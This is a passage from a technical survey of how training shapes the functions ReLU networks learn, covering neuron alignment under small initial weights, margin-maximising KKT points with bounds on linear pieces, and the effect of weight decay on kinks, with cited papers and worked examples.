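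The limit function may also fail to fit the data. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all targets are positive, any two vectors xₖ have a positive dot product. Every D then points into the sector in which the neuron is on for all examples, so G has a single peak and a single neuron could compute the limit function. That function has at most one kink, too few to fit most data. The problem is milder in the five-point example, where every function the theorem allows bends only upwards.

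The theorem is also about the function, not the exact number of pieces. That number can stay near the number of neurons, as with the clusters of kinks in the previous section, because at any finite scale neurons of the same kind point in slightly different directions.

### Shrinking the initial weights in experiments

Maennel and colleagues tested how small the weights must be by multiplying one set of random starting weights by different values of λ. At the plotted values between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, the fitted functions still differed visibly from straight segments, but at λ = 0.1 and below the pieces looked linear. They also tried two-dimensional inputs, using the corners of a square with targets 0, 1, 2 and 3. A network with small initial weights learned a function that two neurons could compute, while larger initial weights produced a more complicated function.

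On MNIST, Maennel and colleagues compared normal training with a greedy procedure that adds neurons one at a time. The procedure tries each unused neuron for a few steps, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and trains the chosen neurons before looking for another. With many training images, the two methods were about equally accurate on test images, and the greedy networks used far fewer neurons than there were images. With fewer images, normal training was clearly better, so the limit of vanishing initial weights doesn't fully describe it. Averages of greedy networks came closer to normal training, which is why they suspect that a large network partly acts as an average of many small greedy ones.

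### Alignment at a finite initial scale

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, later proved that alignment occurs in the first phase without taking the limit of zero initial weights. They start m neurons with weights of size λ/√m, and their result holds for every λ below a threshold that depends on the data but not on m, so it covers even infinitely wide networks. Over a period proportional to ln(1/λ), the weights stay small, and each neuron either aligns with one of the special directions of G or switches off for every example. The exceptions are a few neurons that may start almost exactly opposite to the force on them, and these can take arbitrarily long to turn.

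The proof covers both the squared and the logistic loss. It requires that each neuron's output weight starts at least as large as its input weights, and that G has no saddle points, which are directions where G is level but has no peak or valley. With one input and a bias, G never has saddle points.

Experiments and other proofs agree that neurons align before the loss falls. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes a run with 50 neurons and initial weights of about 10⁻⁶. Apart from those that switched off, the neurons first gathered in two directions, one for each class, and the loss then fell in two sharp drops. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), 1,000 neurons trained on one randomly chosen example at a time also aligned before the loss fell, despite the noise of stochastic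 gradient descent. In further runs with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, the starting weights predicted each neuron's share of the final function.

The number of directions can be large. If all the inputs are at right angles to each other, which is possible only when there are no more examples than input dimensions, the number of special directions grows like 2ⁿ for n examples, so twenty examples give about a million. For such data, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that the neurons still align at the start of training, but they can form many groups. The gathering simplifies a network most when there are many more examples than input dimensions.

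### Three points that no width can fit

If G has too few peaks, a network can lose directions that it needs later. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for sets of three points such as (−0.95, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.95, 1). Two neurons fit these points exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x + 0.05) + max(0, 0.05 − x)

However, G has a single peak, and all the neurons with positive output weights either gather there or switch off. The ones at the peak then grow together and behave like a single neuron, which is on at all three points and so can produce only a straight line over them. Training ends at the least-squares line, which in this example is the constant 0.7 and misses the outer points by 0.3 and the middle one by 0.6.

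No other neuron grows to correct the remaining errors, as recomputing G with those errors shows. Targets minus outputs are now 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron that is on only at the right-hand point has a positive G, so it would grow if its output weight were positive. But no neuron with a positive output weight is still on only at that point, because they have all turned away or switched off. Neurons with negative output weights may still point in useful directions, but they cannot grow because the new G is never negative.

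The result holds for any number of neurons, as long as the initial scale is below a threshold that depends only on the data. It is consistent with earlier theorems in which infinitely wide networks always reach the lowest loss, because those theorems need neurons in every direction throughout training. They guarantee this only for smooth activation functions or infinitely many examples. However, if some input weights start larger than the output weights, some output weights change sign early in training and the network fits the three points.

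Holzmüller and Steinwart's networks also ended up fitting straight lines, but they did so because their kinks hardly moved. Here the neurons turn freely, and the network fails because they all turn toward the same direction. Sahs and colleagues may have seen a related effect at their smallest initial scale, where the kinks gathered at only some of the data points.

### The optimisation threshold

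With enough noisy data, the same gathering can stop a network from fitting noise. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study targets of the form

y = β·x + noise

where x has d coordinates and the network has no biases. Suppose that x and −x are equally likely. Whatever the direction u, a neuron is then on for one half of the inputs, and the other half is its mirror image. The average of G over all possible data is therefore

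G(u) = ½ u·Σβ

where Σ is the matrix of average products of the input coordinates. This function is linear, so it has a single peak, in the direction of Σβ, and a single valley directly opposite. With only a few examples, the actual G has extra bumps from individual points. The forces differ from their averages by at most about √(d log n / n) for n examples, so the bumps flatten out as the data grow.

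Boursier and Flammarion prove that if n is at least of order d³ log d and the initial weights are small enough, a network of any width converges with high probability to

f(x) = max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x)

Here β₊ is the least-squares fit to the examples with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the fit to the rest. The two are nearly equal, so the function is almost linear, though it has two pieces over the data. The training loss stays near the noise level, even if the network has far more neurons than examples and could fit every target. The optimisation threshold is the number of examples beyond which a network stops interpolating.

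The proof relies on some artificial assumptions. No inputs may lie close to the surface β·x = 0, the input coordinates must be nearly uncorrelated, and the output weights must start at least twice as large as the input weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the first and last assumptions in their experiments. They trained a network with 10,000 neurons and 60,000 weights for 8 million steps of stochastic gradient descent, using Gaussian inputs with d = 5 and a noise variance of 0.09.

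Up to about 3,000 examples, the network fitted its training data exactly and predicted much worse than least squares. With more examples, it no longer fitted the data exactly, and its test loss came close to the noise level. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed in directions clearly different from the least-squares fit (a cosine below 0.9 in absolute value). With 5,000 examples, 91% were aligned with it. A few neurons remained unaligned and fitted individual points, which made the training loss slightly lower than that of least squares.

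With d = 10, interpolation stopped at around 10,000 examples, and the network came close to least squares only at around 80,000. Boursier and Flammarion consider the first figure roughly consistent with growth like d³. However, doubling d raised the threshold only about 3.3-fold, whereas d³ growth would raise it eightfold. The theorem guarantees only that d³ log d examples are enough, so a slower increase does not contradict it.

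Gradient descent can also fail to interpolate the data because its steps are too large to settle at an exact fit. To test this explanation, Boursier and Flammarion took a network trained on 8,000 examples and continued training for another 4 million steps while reducing the step size to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss fell only from about 0.082 to just over 0.0815. The network had therefore reached a point where the gradient vanishes, and the step size did not explain its failure to fit the data.

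The threshold also appeared when the target was a sum of five ReLU neurons, though the change was more gradual. Networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, already failed to interpolate 500 examples, and replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam made little difference. The GeLU result is surprising because, in theory, infinitely wide networks with smooth activations should fit the data. Evidently 10,000 neurons are too few for that theory to apply.

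### Failure or benefit

Stopping short of interpolation is a failure if the training targets are accurate and a benefit if they are noisy. If the three points above are exact values of a V-shaped function, the two-neuron fit is right and the constant 0.7 is a poor answer. If they are noisy measurements of a constant, 0.7 is the best estimate and the two-neuron fit reproduces the noise. Training goes through the same steps in both cases because it depends only on the three points.

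In the linear model, the simple answer is the right one. The expected error of the least-squares fit above the noise level shrinks like d/n, whereas a network that fits the noisy targets exactly has an error that does not vanish as the data grow. More data do not always help, though. If a V-shaped target is positive and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, G has a single peak however many examples there are. In the limit of vanishing weights, gathering then removes a direction that the network needs.

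Larger initial weights preserve more directions and make the data easier to fit, but they move training towards the kernel regime. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice.

### Deeper networks

Maennel and colleagues saw the same simple functions when they trained deep networks on the five points, but they analysed only networks with one hidden layer. Some of the theory carries over to deeper networks. In a network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive λ multiplies the output by λᴸ. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) shows that in networks with this kind of scaling, the weights, taken together as one long vector, settle into a fixed direction while they are still small.

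Some neurons can have zero weights in this direction. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), such neurons stay inactive after the other weights have grown, until training nears the next saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, prove a similar result under certain conditions. They assume that the gradient is continuous, but in ReLU networks it jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off.

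Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, treat the ReLU directly. The point where all weights are zero is itself a saddle point, and they study the direction in which the loss falls fastest as the weights leave it. In that direction, the weight matrices of the later layers are close to rank one, which means that all the neurons in a layer respond to almost the same combination of inputs. More precisely, the share of a layer's weights that does not fit this pattern, measured by squared singular values, is at most

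8c / (√ℓ − c)

in layer ℓ, where c depends on the data and on how fast the loss can fall. The bound is weak for networks of ordinary depth. With c = 1, it drops below 100% only after layer 81.

The effect itself appears much earlier. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights, and the loss fell in steps, with two plateaus. After the first drop, a single direction dominated every layer, most strongly in layers 4 to 6. A second emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network.

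A network with low-rank weight matrices can still have many pieces. The sawtooth's weight matrices also have rank one, and its folds come from the biases, which Bantzis and colleagues leave out. But they prove that the ReLUs in the later layers have almost no effect in the fastest direction, because nearly all of their inputs are positive. Those layers therefore add almost no bending when the network first starts to learn. If every layer has exactly rank one and no biases, the network computes the function of a single neuron, so it has two pieces at any depth.

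The early layers can be more complicated than rank one. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points on a circle with alternating targets and trained three-layer networks on them. The best rank-one direction lowers the loss at a speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. Training reached the faster direction more often in wider networks.

The theorem covers only the first departure from zero, and it does not prove that gradient descent finds the fastest direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then passes a series of saddle points, and that at each one the network starts to pass more information through its narrowest layer. In *Compressive Sensing*, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) still describe extending early alignment beyond two layers as "widely open".

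## How the classification loss limits the number of pieces

With both large and small initial weights, the function that training reaches depends on how training starts. Most results showing this use the squared loss, where training can stop once the network fits the data. The usual classification losses never reach zero, so gradient flow never stops changing the weights. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) use this fact in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* to derive a limit on the number of pieces for networks with one input and one hidden layer. The limit does not depend on the initial weights or the width.

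### Why the weights grow without limit

Suppose each training example has a label y of 1 or −1, and the network predicts the label from the sign of its output f(x). The margin of an example is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss of an example is e^(−margin), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Both approach zero as the margin grows but never reach it.

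In a network with one hidden layer, doubling all the weights and hidden biases quadruples the output. If the network already classifies every example correctly, this quadruples every margin and lowers the loss without changing any answer or moving any kink. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that once the average loss is low enough, gradient flow drives it to zero and the size of the weights to infinity. For n examples, the average must fall below 1/n for the exponential loss or (ln 2)/n for the logistic loss, which guarantees that every margin is positive.

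The proof covers homogeneous networks of any depth, meaning those in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. For one hidden layer, L is 2. Skip connections and biases after the first hidden layer break this property.

The overall scale of the weight vector θ affects neither the answers nor the kinks, so only its direction matters. Lyu and Li compare directions by the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin of any example divided by |θ|^L. They show that a slightly smoothed version of it never decreases once the loss is below the threshold. The direction could still circle for ever, as it does under gradient flow on some smooth homogeneous functions. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for homogeneous networks with the usual kinds of layers by proving that the path of the direction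 has finite length, so the direction converges.

### Where the direction settles

The limit is related to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

minimise ½|θ|², subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Solving this problem is the same as finding the direction with the largest normalised margin. For example, if a network with one hidden layer has |θ| = 1 and a smallest margin of 0.01, its weights must be 10 times as large to reach a margin of 1. If the smallest margin is 0.04, weights 5 times as large are enough.

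Gradient flow does not necessarily solve the problem, but its direction converges to that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. At a KKT point, every margin is at least 1 and

θ = λ₁∇q₁ + … + λₙ∇qₙ

where qᵢ is the margin of example i and ∇qᵢ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The numbers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero for every example with a margin above 1. Vardi compares a KKT point to a point where an ordinary function has zero gradient. Every minimum is such a point, but not every such point is a minimum.

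A rough argument shows why gradient flow ends up there. With the exponential loss, θ moves in the direction of the sum of e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ. Once the direction of θ has settled, θ only grows in length, so it must point in the same direction as this sum. The examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the sum. If two examples have margins of 10 and 11, the factor e^(−qᵢ) is about 2.7 times as large for the first as for the second. Once the weights have grown enough to make the margins 100 and 110, it is about 22,000 times as large. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin, called the margin examples, contribute to the sum. This is the KKT condition once we rescale that margin to 1.

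Safran and colleagues give an example in which gradient flow misses the largest margin. A network with two neurons learns the inputs 4 and −4, both with label 1. The first neuron starts with v = b = 1 and w = 0, and the second with all its weights at zero, so the output is 1 everywhere. The two examples' gradients for w cancel, so w stays at zero, and the second neuron has zero gradient. Training only increases v and b, which stay equal. Rescaled to a margin of 1, the network has |θ|² = 2. But the function |x|/4, which two neurons can also compute, has the same margins with |θ|² = 1. The starting point is contrived, since it needs exact zeros and exact symmetry. The example also shows that the largest margin need not mean the fewest pieces, because the constant function has one piece and |x|/4 has two.

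### At most 32r + 67 pieces

The theorem of Safran and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer of any width and labels that change at most r times as the input increases. If the average loss ever falls below the threshold, the function in the limiting direction has at most 32r + 67 pieces.

With three label changes, the limit is 163 pieces, whether the network has 1,000 neurons or a million. Any network that classifies the examples correctly needs at least three pieces, since each piece is a straight line and can cross zero only once. Safran and colleagues note that they kept the proof simple rather than looking for the best constants.

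The proof starts from the KKT condition for a single neuron. Written out for its input weight and bias, the condition is

wⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the margin examples for which neuron j is on)

bⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢyᵢ over the same examples)

If a kink lies exactly on an example, that example may count in part. The neuron's kink is at −bⱼ/wⱼ, where vⱼ cancels, so all neurons that are on for the same margin examples have the same kink. If a neuron's kink lies between two neighbouring margin examples, the neuron is on either for all the margin examples to the right of the kink or for all those to the left. Each gap between neighbouring margin examples therefore contains at most two kinks, however many neurons the network has.

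This alone would allow the number of kinks to grow with the number of margin examples, so the next step uses the labels. Take a stretch of positive inputs that all have label 1. Suppose two neurons with negative output weights have kinks at x and x′ in this stretch, with x < x′, and both are on to the right of their kinks. The neuron with its kink at x′ is on for fewer examples, and the missing ones all have positive inputs and positive labels. Its values of w/v and b/v are therefore no larger than the other neuron's, and since x′ is positive, the same is true of (wx′ + b)/v. But (wx′ + b)/v is zero for the neuron with its kink at x′ and negative for the other neuron, which is on at x′ and has negative v. This is a contradiction, so the stretch has at most one such kink. The same holds for neurons that are on to the left, so the slope of f can fall at no more than two points in the stretch.

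At each margin example in the stretch, f is exactly 1. Between two neighbouring ones, f can stay at 1, rise above it or dip below it. f can rise and return to 1 only if its slope decreases somewhere in the gap, so this happens in at most two gaps. The slope must also decrease somewhere between any two dips, so f dips in at most five gaps. In all the other gaps f is flat. The gaps where f is not flat, at most seven, have at most four kinks each, counting their ends. Adding the two ends of the stretch gives at most 30 kinks per stretch. The argument treats positive and negative inputs separately, so there are up to r + 2 stretches, with at most 2(r + 3) further kinks outside them. The total is at most 30(r + 2) + 2(r + 3) = 32r + 66 kinks, and so at most 32r + 67 pieces.

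### How many examples are enough

A function with few pieces can change sign only a few times, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels on many points. Safran and colleagues use this to bound the error on new inputs. If the training inputs are independent draws from some distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limiting network misclassifies at most a share ε of new inputs, provided that

n ≥ C₀ × (r ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

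for some constant C₀. The width of the network does not appear, so making the network wider does not require more examples. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of examples. Safran and colleagues do not give a value for C₀, so the formula does not provide an actual sample size.

### Classifying every example correctly

The bound on the number of pieces holds for any initial weights, but only after the loss has fallen below the threshold. To guarantee that gradient flow reaches the threshold, Safran and colleagues need very unusual initial weights. Suppose that 1,000 inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the labels change at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and we want a 90% chance of reaching the threshold. Their conditions require about 81,000 neurons, with a standard deviation of at least 2 × 10¹³ for the hidden weights and biases and at most about 10⁻²⁰ for the output weights.

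The hidden weights are so large that the kinks barely move, as in the kernel regime, and the network fits the data by changing its output weights. If there are at least three kinks between neighbouring label changes, some change to the output weights always lowers the loss until it reaches 1/(2n), which is below the threshold for both losses. The required width depends on the length of the shortest stretch with a single label, not on the number of examples. Some extra width is unavoidable because, with Gaussian weights and inputs between −1 and 1, about a quarter of the neurons are off for every input and never change. Safran and colleagues use this to construct a target for which, with probability at least ¼, a network of width 1.3r never gets its average loss on new data below 1/160, however many examples it trains on.

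In principle, both halves of the theorem can apply to the same training run, but no feasible run lasts long enough. Gradient flow keeps v² − w² − b² constant for each neuron under any loss, but at a KKT point every neuron that still contributes has v² = w² + b². In the example above, w² + b² typically starts near 10²⁷, so the output weights must grow far beyond 10¹³ before the network resembles a KKT point. The squared size of the weights grows only like the logarithm of the training time. These are worst-case conditions, and training from ordinary weights may well reach the threshold, but the theorem does not cover that case.

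### How many pieces are really left

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) solve the smallest-weights problem exactly in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*. They assume at least three label changes, with the first two stretches of equal labels at negative inputs and the last two at positive inputs. The solution is then unique as a function and has exactly r pieces, the fewest possible. To construct it, we draw a straight line for each pair of neighbouring examples with different labels, with the value 1 at the positive example and −1 at the negative one. Each kink is at the point where two neighbouring lines meet.

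For example, suppose the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 have the labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The three lines are −2x − 3, x and −2x + 3, and they meet at x = −1 and x = 1. The solution has three pieces, while the upper bound from the theorem of Safran and colleagues is 163.

Gradient flow may stop at a KKT point that does not solve the problem. Drabik and colleagues construct such a point for eight examples with six label changes. Their function has more than the minimum of five kinks, and their network has only six neurons, so the function has exactly six kinks and seven pieces. That is one piece more than necessary, while the general bound is 259.

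Adding a skip connection, here a linear term a₀x + b₀ with no penalty on a₀ and b₀, removes these poor KKT points. Every KKT point then solves the problem and has r pieces. But the skip connection also makes the network non-homogeneous, so the proof that gradient flow converges to a KKT point no longer applies.

It is not known which KKT points gradient flow reaches without a skip connection. Drabik and colleagues trained networks with Adam on the logistic loss plus a small weight penalty. Without a skip connection, the best runs reached the lowest possible loss, but the average loss across runs usually stayed well above it. With a skip connection, training consistently came close to the lowest loss. They did not repeat the experiment without the penalty, and they note that this may be difficult because the direction of the weights may converge too slowly.

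### Finite time and finite steps

Like the results for small initial weights, the theorem describes the function that the network approaches, and the network can have far more pieces at every finite time. Suppose it has 10,000 neurons with Gaussian initial weights and all the data lie between −1 and 1. About 2,500 neurons are off for every example, so their kinks stay where they started, outside the data. These neurons don't affect the limit because the other weights become infinitely larger, but at any finite time they give the function more than 2,500 pieces over the whole line. Kinks that share a limit can also remain slightly apart during training.

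Convergence can be extremely slow. For one hidden layer, Lyu and Li show that |θ| grows like the square root of ln t, so doubling |θ|² takes roughly the square of the training time. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, and the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

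According to Vardi, a linear classifier's distance from the largest-margin direction shrinks only like 1/ln T after T steps. The classifier can predict well much sooner, because it reaches a sufficient margin on most examples long before it converges. Vardi also notes that the initial weights matter if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰. In certain linear networks, large initial weights then lead to the kernel-regime solution.

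After a finite training time, the weights satisfy the KKT conditions only approximately, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The proof of the piece bound uses the exact conditions, so it doesn't limit the number of pieces for these weights.

The results for gradient flow also don't fully carry over to gradient descent. Lyu and Li extend their results to finite steps only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. Safran and colleagues show that gradient descent also reaches the loss threshold, but not that it then converges to a KKT point. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) bounds the lowest loss reached with finite steps, even if the loss sometimes rises, but only for one small ReLU model trained on three points.

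### Noisy labels

The number r includes every label change in the training data, even those caused by errors. Suppose 1,000 examples lie on a line and each label is wrong with probability 10%. Two neighbouring examples with the same true label then have different training labels with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so there are about 180 label changes. Every network that fits all the labels needs about 180 pieces, and the bound of Safran and colleagues exceeds 5,800. The bound is useless here, since 999 straight segments are enough to join all the points.

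The bound on the error for new inputs also assumes that the labels are correct. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) analyses the KKT points for noisy labels, mainly to determine when a network can fit the wrong labels and still predict well.

### Networks with many inputs

No counterpart of the 32r + 67 bound is known for ReLU networks with many inputs, but the KKT conditions are very informative when the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for networks with the leaky ReLU, max(z, γz), which has a small slope γ for negative inputs where the ReLU has slope zero. The networks have one hidden layer and no biases, and only the hidden weights change during training.

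Frei and colleagues prove that at every KKT point, all neurons with positive output weights are identical, and so are all those with negative output weights. Two neurons can therefore compute the limiting function, which has at most four pieces. By comparison, a random network with 100 neurons and at least 100 inputs starts with 2¹⁰⁰ activation regions. The limiting function's boundary between the two classes is a hyperplane through the origin. The KKT point is also the only solution of the smallest-weights problem, so gradient flow reaches the largest margin, which it fails to do in the two-neuron example.

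The condition on the data is strict. For Gaussian inputs, the input dimension must be at least about n², ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, which would allow only about 55 images. With so few examples, a linear function always separates the classes, so one piece would be enough.

Frei and colleagues also prove a result for gradient descent with finite steps, using a smoothed leaky ReLU and small initial weights. A single step reduces the stable rank of the hidden weights to at most a constant, whatever the number of neurons, inputs or examples, and it stays low throughout training. The stable rank roughly measures how many directions the neurons spread over.

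In experiments on CIFAR-10, which does not satisfy the condition, the scale of the initial weights had a large effect. With TensorFlow's default initialisation, the stable rank of a network with 512 neurons never fell below 74. With smaller initial weights, the stable rank quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. The KKT theorem does not cover such data, so it leaves open whether the difference would disappear with longer training.

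*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) uses the same conditions to show that some leaky ReLU networks can fit noisy labels and still predict well. The proof applies only when the boundary between the classes is linear, and it leaves open whether the same is true of ReLU networks.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a bound for more general data, but for a different training method. It considers infinitely wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on the weights. As the noise goes to zero, the function bends along at most 2P − 1 hyperplanes, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups. The bound does not depend on the width or the number of label changes. It can be very large, since a line can divide 1,000 points in a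 plane in about half a million ways.

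## What weight decay does to the number of kinks

The classification loss steers gradient flow towards small weights for a given margin, although the loss itself contains no penalty on their size. Weight decay adds such a penalty to any loss:

training loss + (λ/2) × (v₁² + w₁² + … + vₘ² + wₘ²)

λ is the strength of the penalty. Some implementations also penalise the hidden biases and others do not, and this choice determines whether the penalty favours functions with few kinks. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, theorists know exactly which functions have the lowest penalty, but they know much less about whether training finds them.

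### Weight decay as a cost on bending

Take a single neuron, v max(0, wx + b). Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves its output unchanged, but half the sum of its squared weights becomes

½ (v²/c² + c²w²)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, where it equals |v||w|. For example, its value is 50.005 for v = 10 and w = 0.1, but only 1 for v = w = 1, which gives the same slope change. When every neuron is balanced, the penalty equals λ times the sum of |vⱼ||wⱼ|. With one input, vⱼ|wⱼ| is the slope change at kink j, so the sum is the total slope change, the integral of |f″|, unless neurons with kinks at the same point partly cancel.

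The exact formula comes from Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* If the biases carry no penalty, the lowest cost of a function f is the larger of two numbers:

∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|

The second number is there because even a straight line needs neurons. The function f(x) = x has no kinks, but the network must build it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has a penalty of 2. To avoid this, many papers add an unpenalized linear term ax + c, so the penalty is just the total slope change.

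In the kernel regime, producing a given amount of bending takes a smaller total squared weight change when many neurons share it. With weight decay on both layers, sharing does not reduce the penalty, because a neuron that provides less bending can have smaller input and output weights, which makes its minimum penalty proportional to the bending it provides.

### Joining the dots and the fits that tie with it

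Between two neighbouring examples, every exact fit has the same average slope as the straight segment that joins them. As x increases, the slope of the fit must therefore reach or pass the slope of each segment in turn. Its total change is at least the sum of the differences between neighbouring segments. A function that simply joins the dots changes slope by exactly this amount, so it is always a cheapest fit, as Savarese and colleagues prove. (Without the free linear term, the cheapest version may also bend at the two outermost examples.)

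Suppose the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the targets 0, 0, 1 and 3. Connecting these points with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, so the function has two kinks of size 1, at 1 and 2, and a penalty of 2. The function 2 max(0, x − 1.5) also passes through all four points and has the same penalty, but only one kink, of size 2. The penalty is also 2 for any collection of upward kinks between 1 and 2 whose sizes add up to 2 and whose average position, weighted by size, is 1.5, so a network could use a thousand kinks. Replacing the kinks with the smooth curve (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 gives a penalty of 2 as well. Plain weight decay therefore limits how much a function bends, but does not favour a small number of kinks.

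Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describes all the cheapest fits when the linear term is free. Give each interior example a sign: plus if the joining segments get steeper there, minus if they get less steep, and zero if the example lies on a straight line with its neighbours. Every cheapest fit then follows these rules:

- It joins the dots up to the second example and after the second-to-last one.
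- It is straight on both sides of an example with sign zero.
- It is straight between neighbouring examples with opposite signs.
- Between neighbouring examples that are both plus, it can bend upwards in any way that keeps it convex and at or below the joining segment. Between two minuses, it can bend downwards in the same way.

Under the last rule, a fit can bend only within a small triangle, which in the four-point example has corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1). The fit that joins the dots follows the upper side, from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The single-kink fit follows the two lower sides, and every other minimum-penalty fit runs between these two. Hanin also shows that no minimum-penalty fit is steeper than the steepest segment joining neighbouring data points, however many kinks it has.

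The lowest-penalty fit is therefore unique exactly when no two neighbouring interior examples have the same non-zero sign. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* and derive the fewest kinks that a lowest-penalty fit can have. A run of k neighbouring examples with the same sign needs k/2 kinks, rounded up, while connecting neighbouring examples with straight lines uses k. For 20 examples on a parabola, the 18 interior ones form a single run, so connecting them with straight lines takes 18 kinks and the sparsest lowest-penalty fit takes 9. The paper also gives an algorithm that constructs this sparsest fit in at most two passes through the data. Gradient descent with weight decay doesn't include such a procedure, and the penalty is the same for a lowest-penalty fit with 9 kinks as for one with 500.

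### When the network does not fit exactly

The ties concern the limit of very small λ, in which the network fits every example. A larger λ can remove kinks by making the fit less accurate. Take the points (−1, 0.3), (0, 0) and (1, 0.3), a squared loss with a factor of ½, and an unpenalised linear term. An exact fit needs a kink at zero where the slope changes by 0.6. Minimising the loss plus λ times the slope change reduces that change to 0.6 − 6λ, which is 0.3 at λ = 0.05. From λ = 0.1 upwards the kink disappears, and the best function is the constant 0.2.

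Debarre and colleagues show that the same geometry applies at every λ. Each λ has a single set of adjusted targets, and the best solutions are the exact fits to those targets with the smallest penalty. In the three-point example with λ = 0.05, the adjusted targets are 0.25, 0.1 and 0.25. The number of kinks tends to fall as λ grows, and above some finite λ only a straight line remains. But wherever two neighbouring adjusted targets bend the same way, solutions with one kink and solutions with many are again equally good.

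### Penalising the biases too

If the penalty includes the biases, the cost of a balanced neuron becomes |v|√(w² + b²). Its kink lies at x = −b/w, so this equals |v||w|√(1 + x²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that, with a free linear term, the lowest cost of a function is

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

Each slope change now costs more the further it lies from zero. This breaks the tie between the fits to the four points:

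| Fit | Kinks | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kink of size 2 at 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.606 |
| Ten kinks of size 0.2 at 1.05, 1.15, …, 1.95 | 10 | 2 | 3.620 |
| Joining the dots | 2 | 2 | 3.650 |

The single kink has the lowest penalty because √(1 + x²) curves upwards. Moving half of the bend left and the other half right by the same distance reduces the penalty on the left by less than it increases it on the right. The advantage is only about 1%, though, and it depends on where the data lie. If the inputs were 100, 101, 102 and 103, the penalty for the single kink would be about 203.01, less than a millionth below the penalty for joining the dots. Far from zero, √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line, so the fits have nearly the same penalty. Subtracting the average from the inputs, a common step before training, should therefore strengthen the preference for few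 kinks.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the lowest-penalty fit is now always unique and has at most n − 1 kinks for n examples. Their main theorem assumes that the data contain no six neighbouring examples that bend the same way throughout and include no three in a straight line. Under this condition, the lowest-penalty fit has as few kinks as any function that passes through the examples. They note that data from a function with a few straight pieces satisfy the condition, while data from a parabola may not. For classification with one input, the lowest-penalty function that gives every example a margin of at least 1 always has the fewest kinks, whatever the data. Both proofs need the free linear term.

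### Six points on a parabola

The condition on six neighbouring examples does more than make the proof easier. Take the inputs −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 with the targets 25, 9, 1, 1, 9 and 25, which lie on y = x². The segments joining neighbouring points have slopes −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Fitting the points takes at least two kinks, and there is only one way to place two.

| Fit | Slope changes | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
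|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinks | 8 at −2 and 8 at 2 | 16 | 35.8 |
| Three kinks | 4 at −3, 8 at 0 and 4 at 3 | 16 | 33.3 |
| Joining the dots | 4 at −3, −1, 1 and 3 | 16 | 36.6 |

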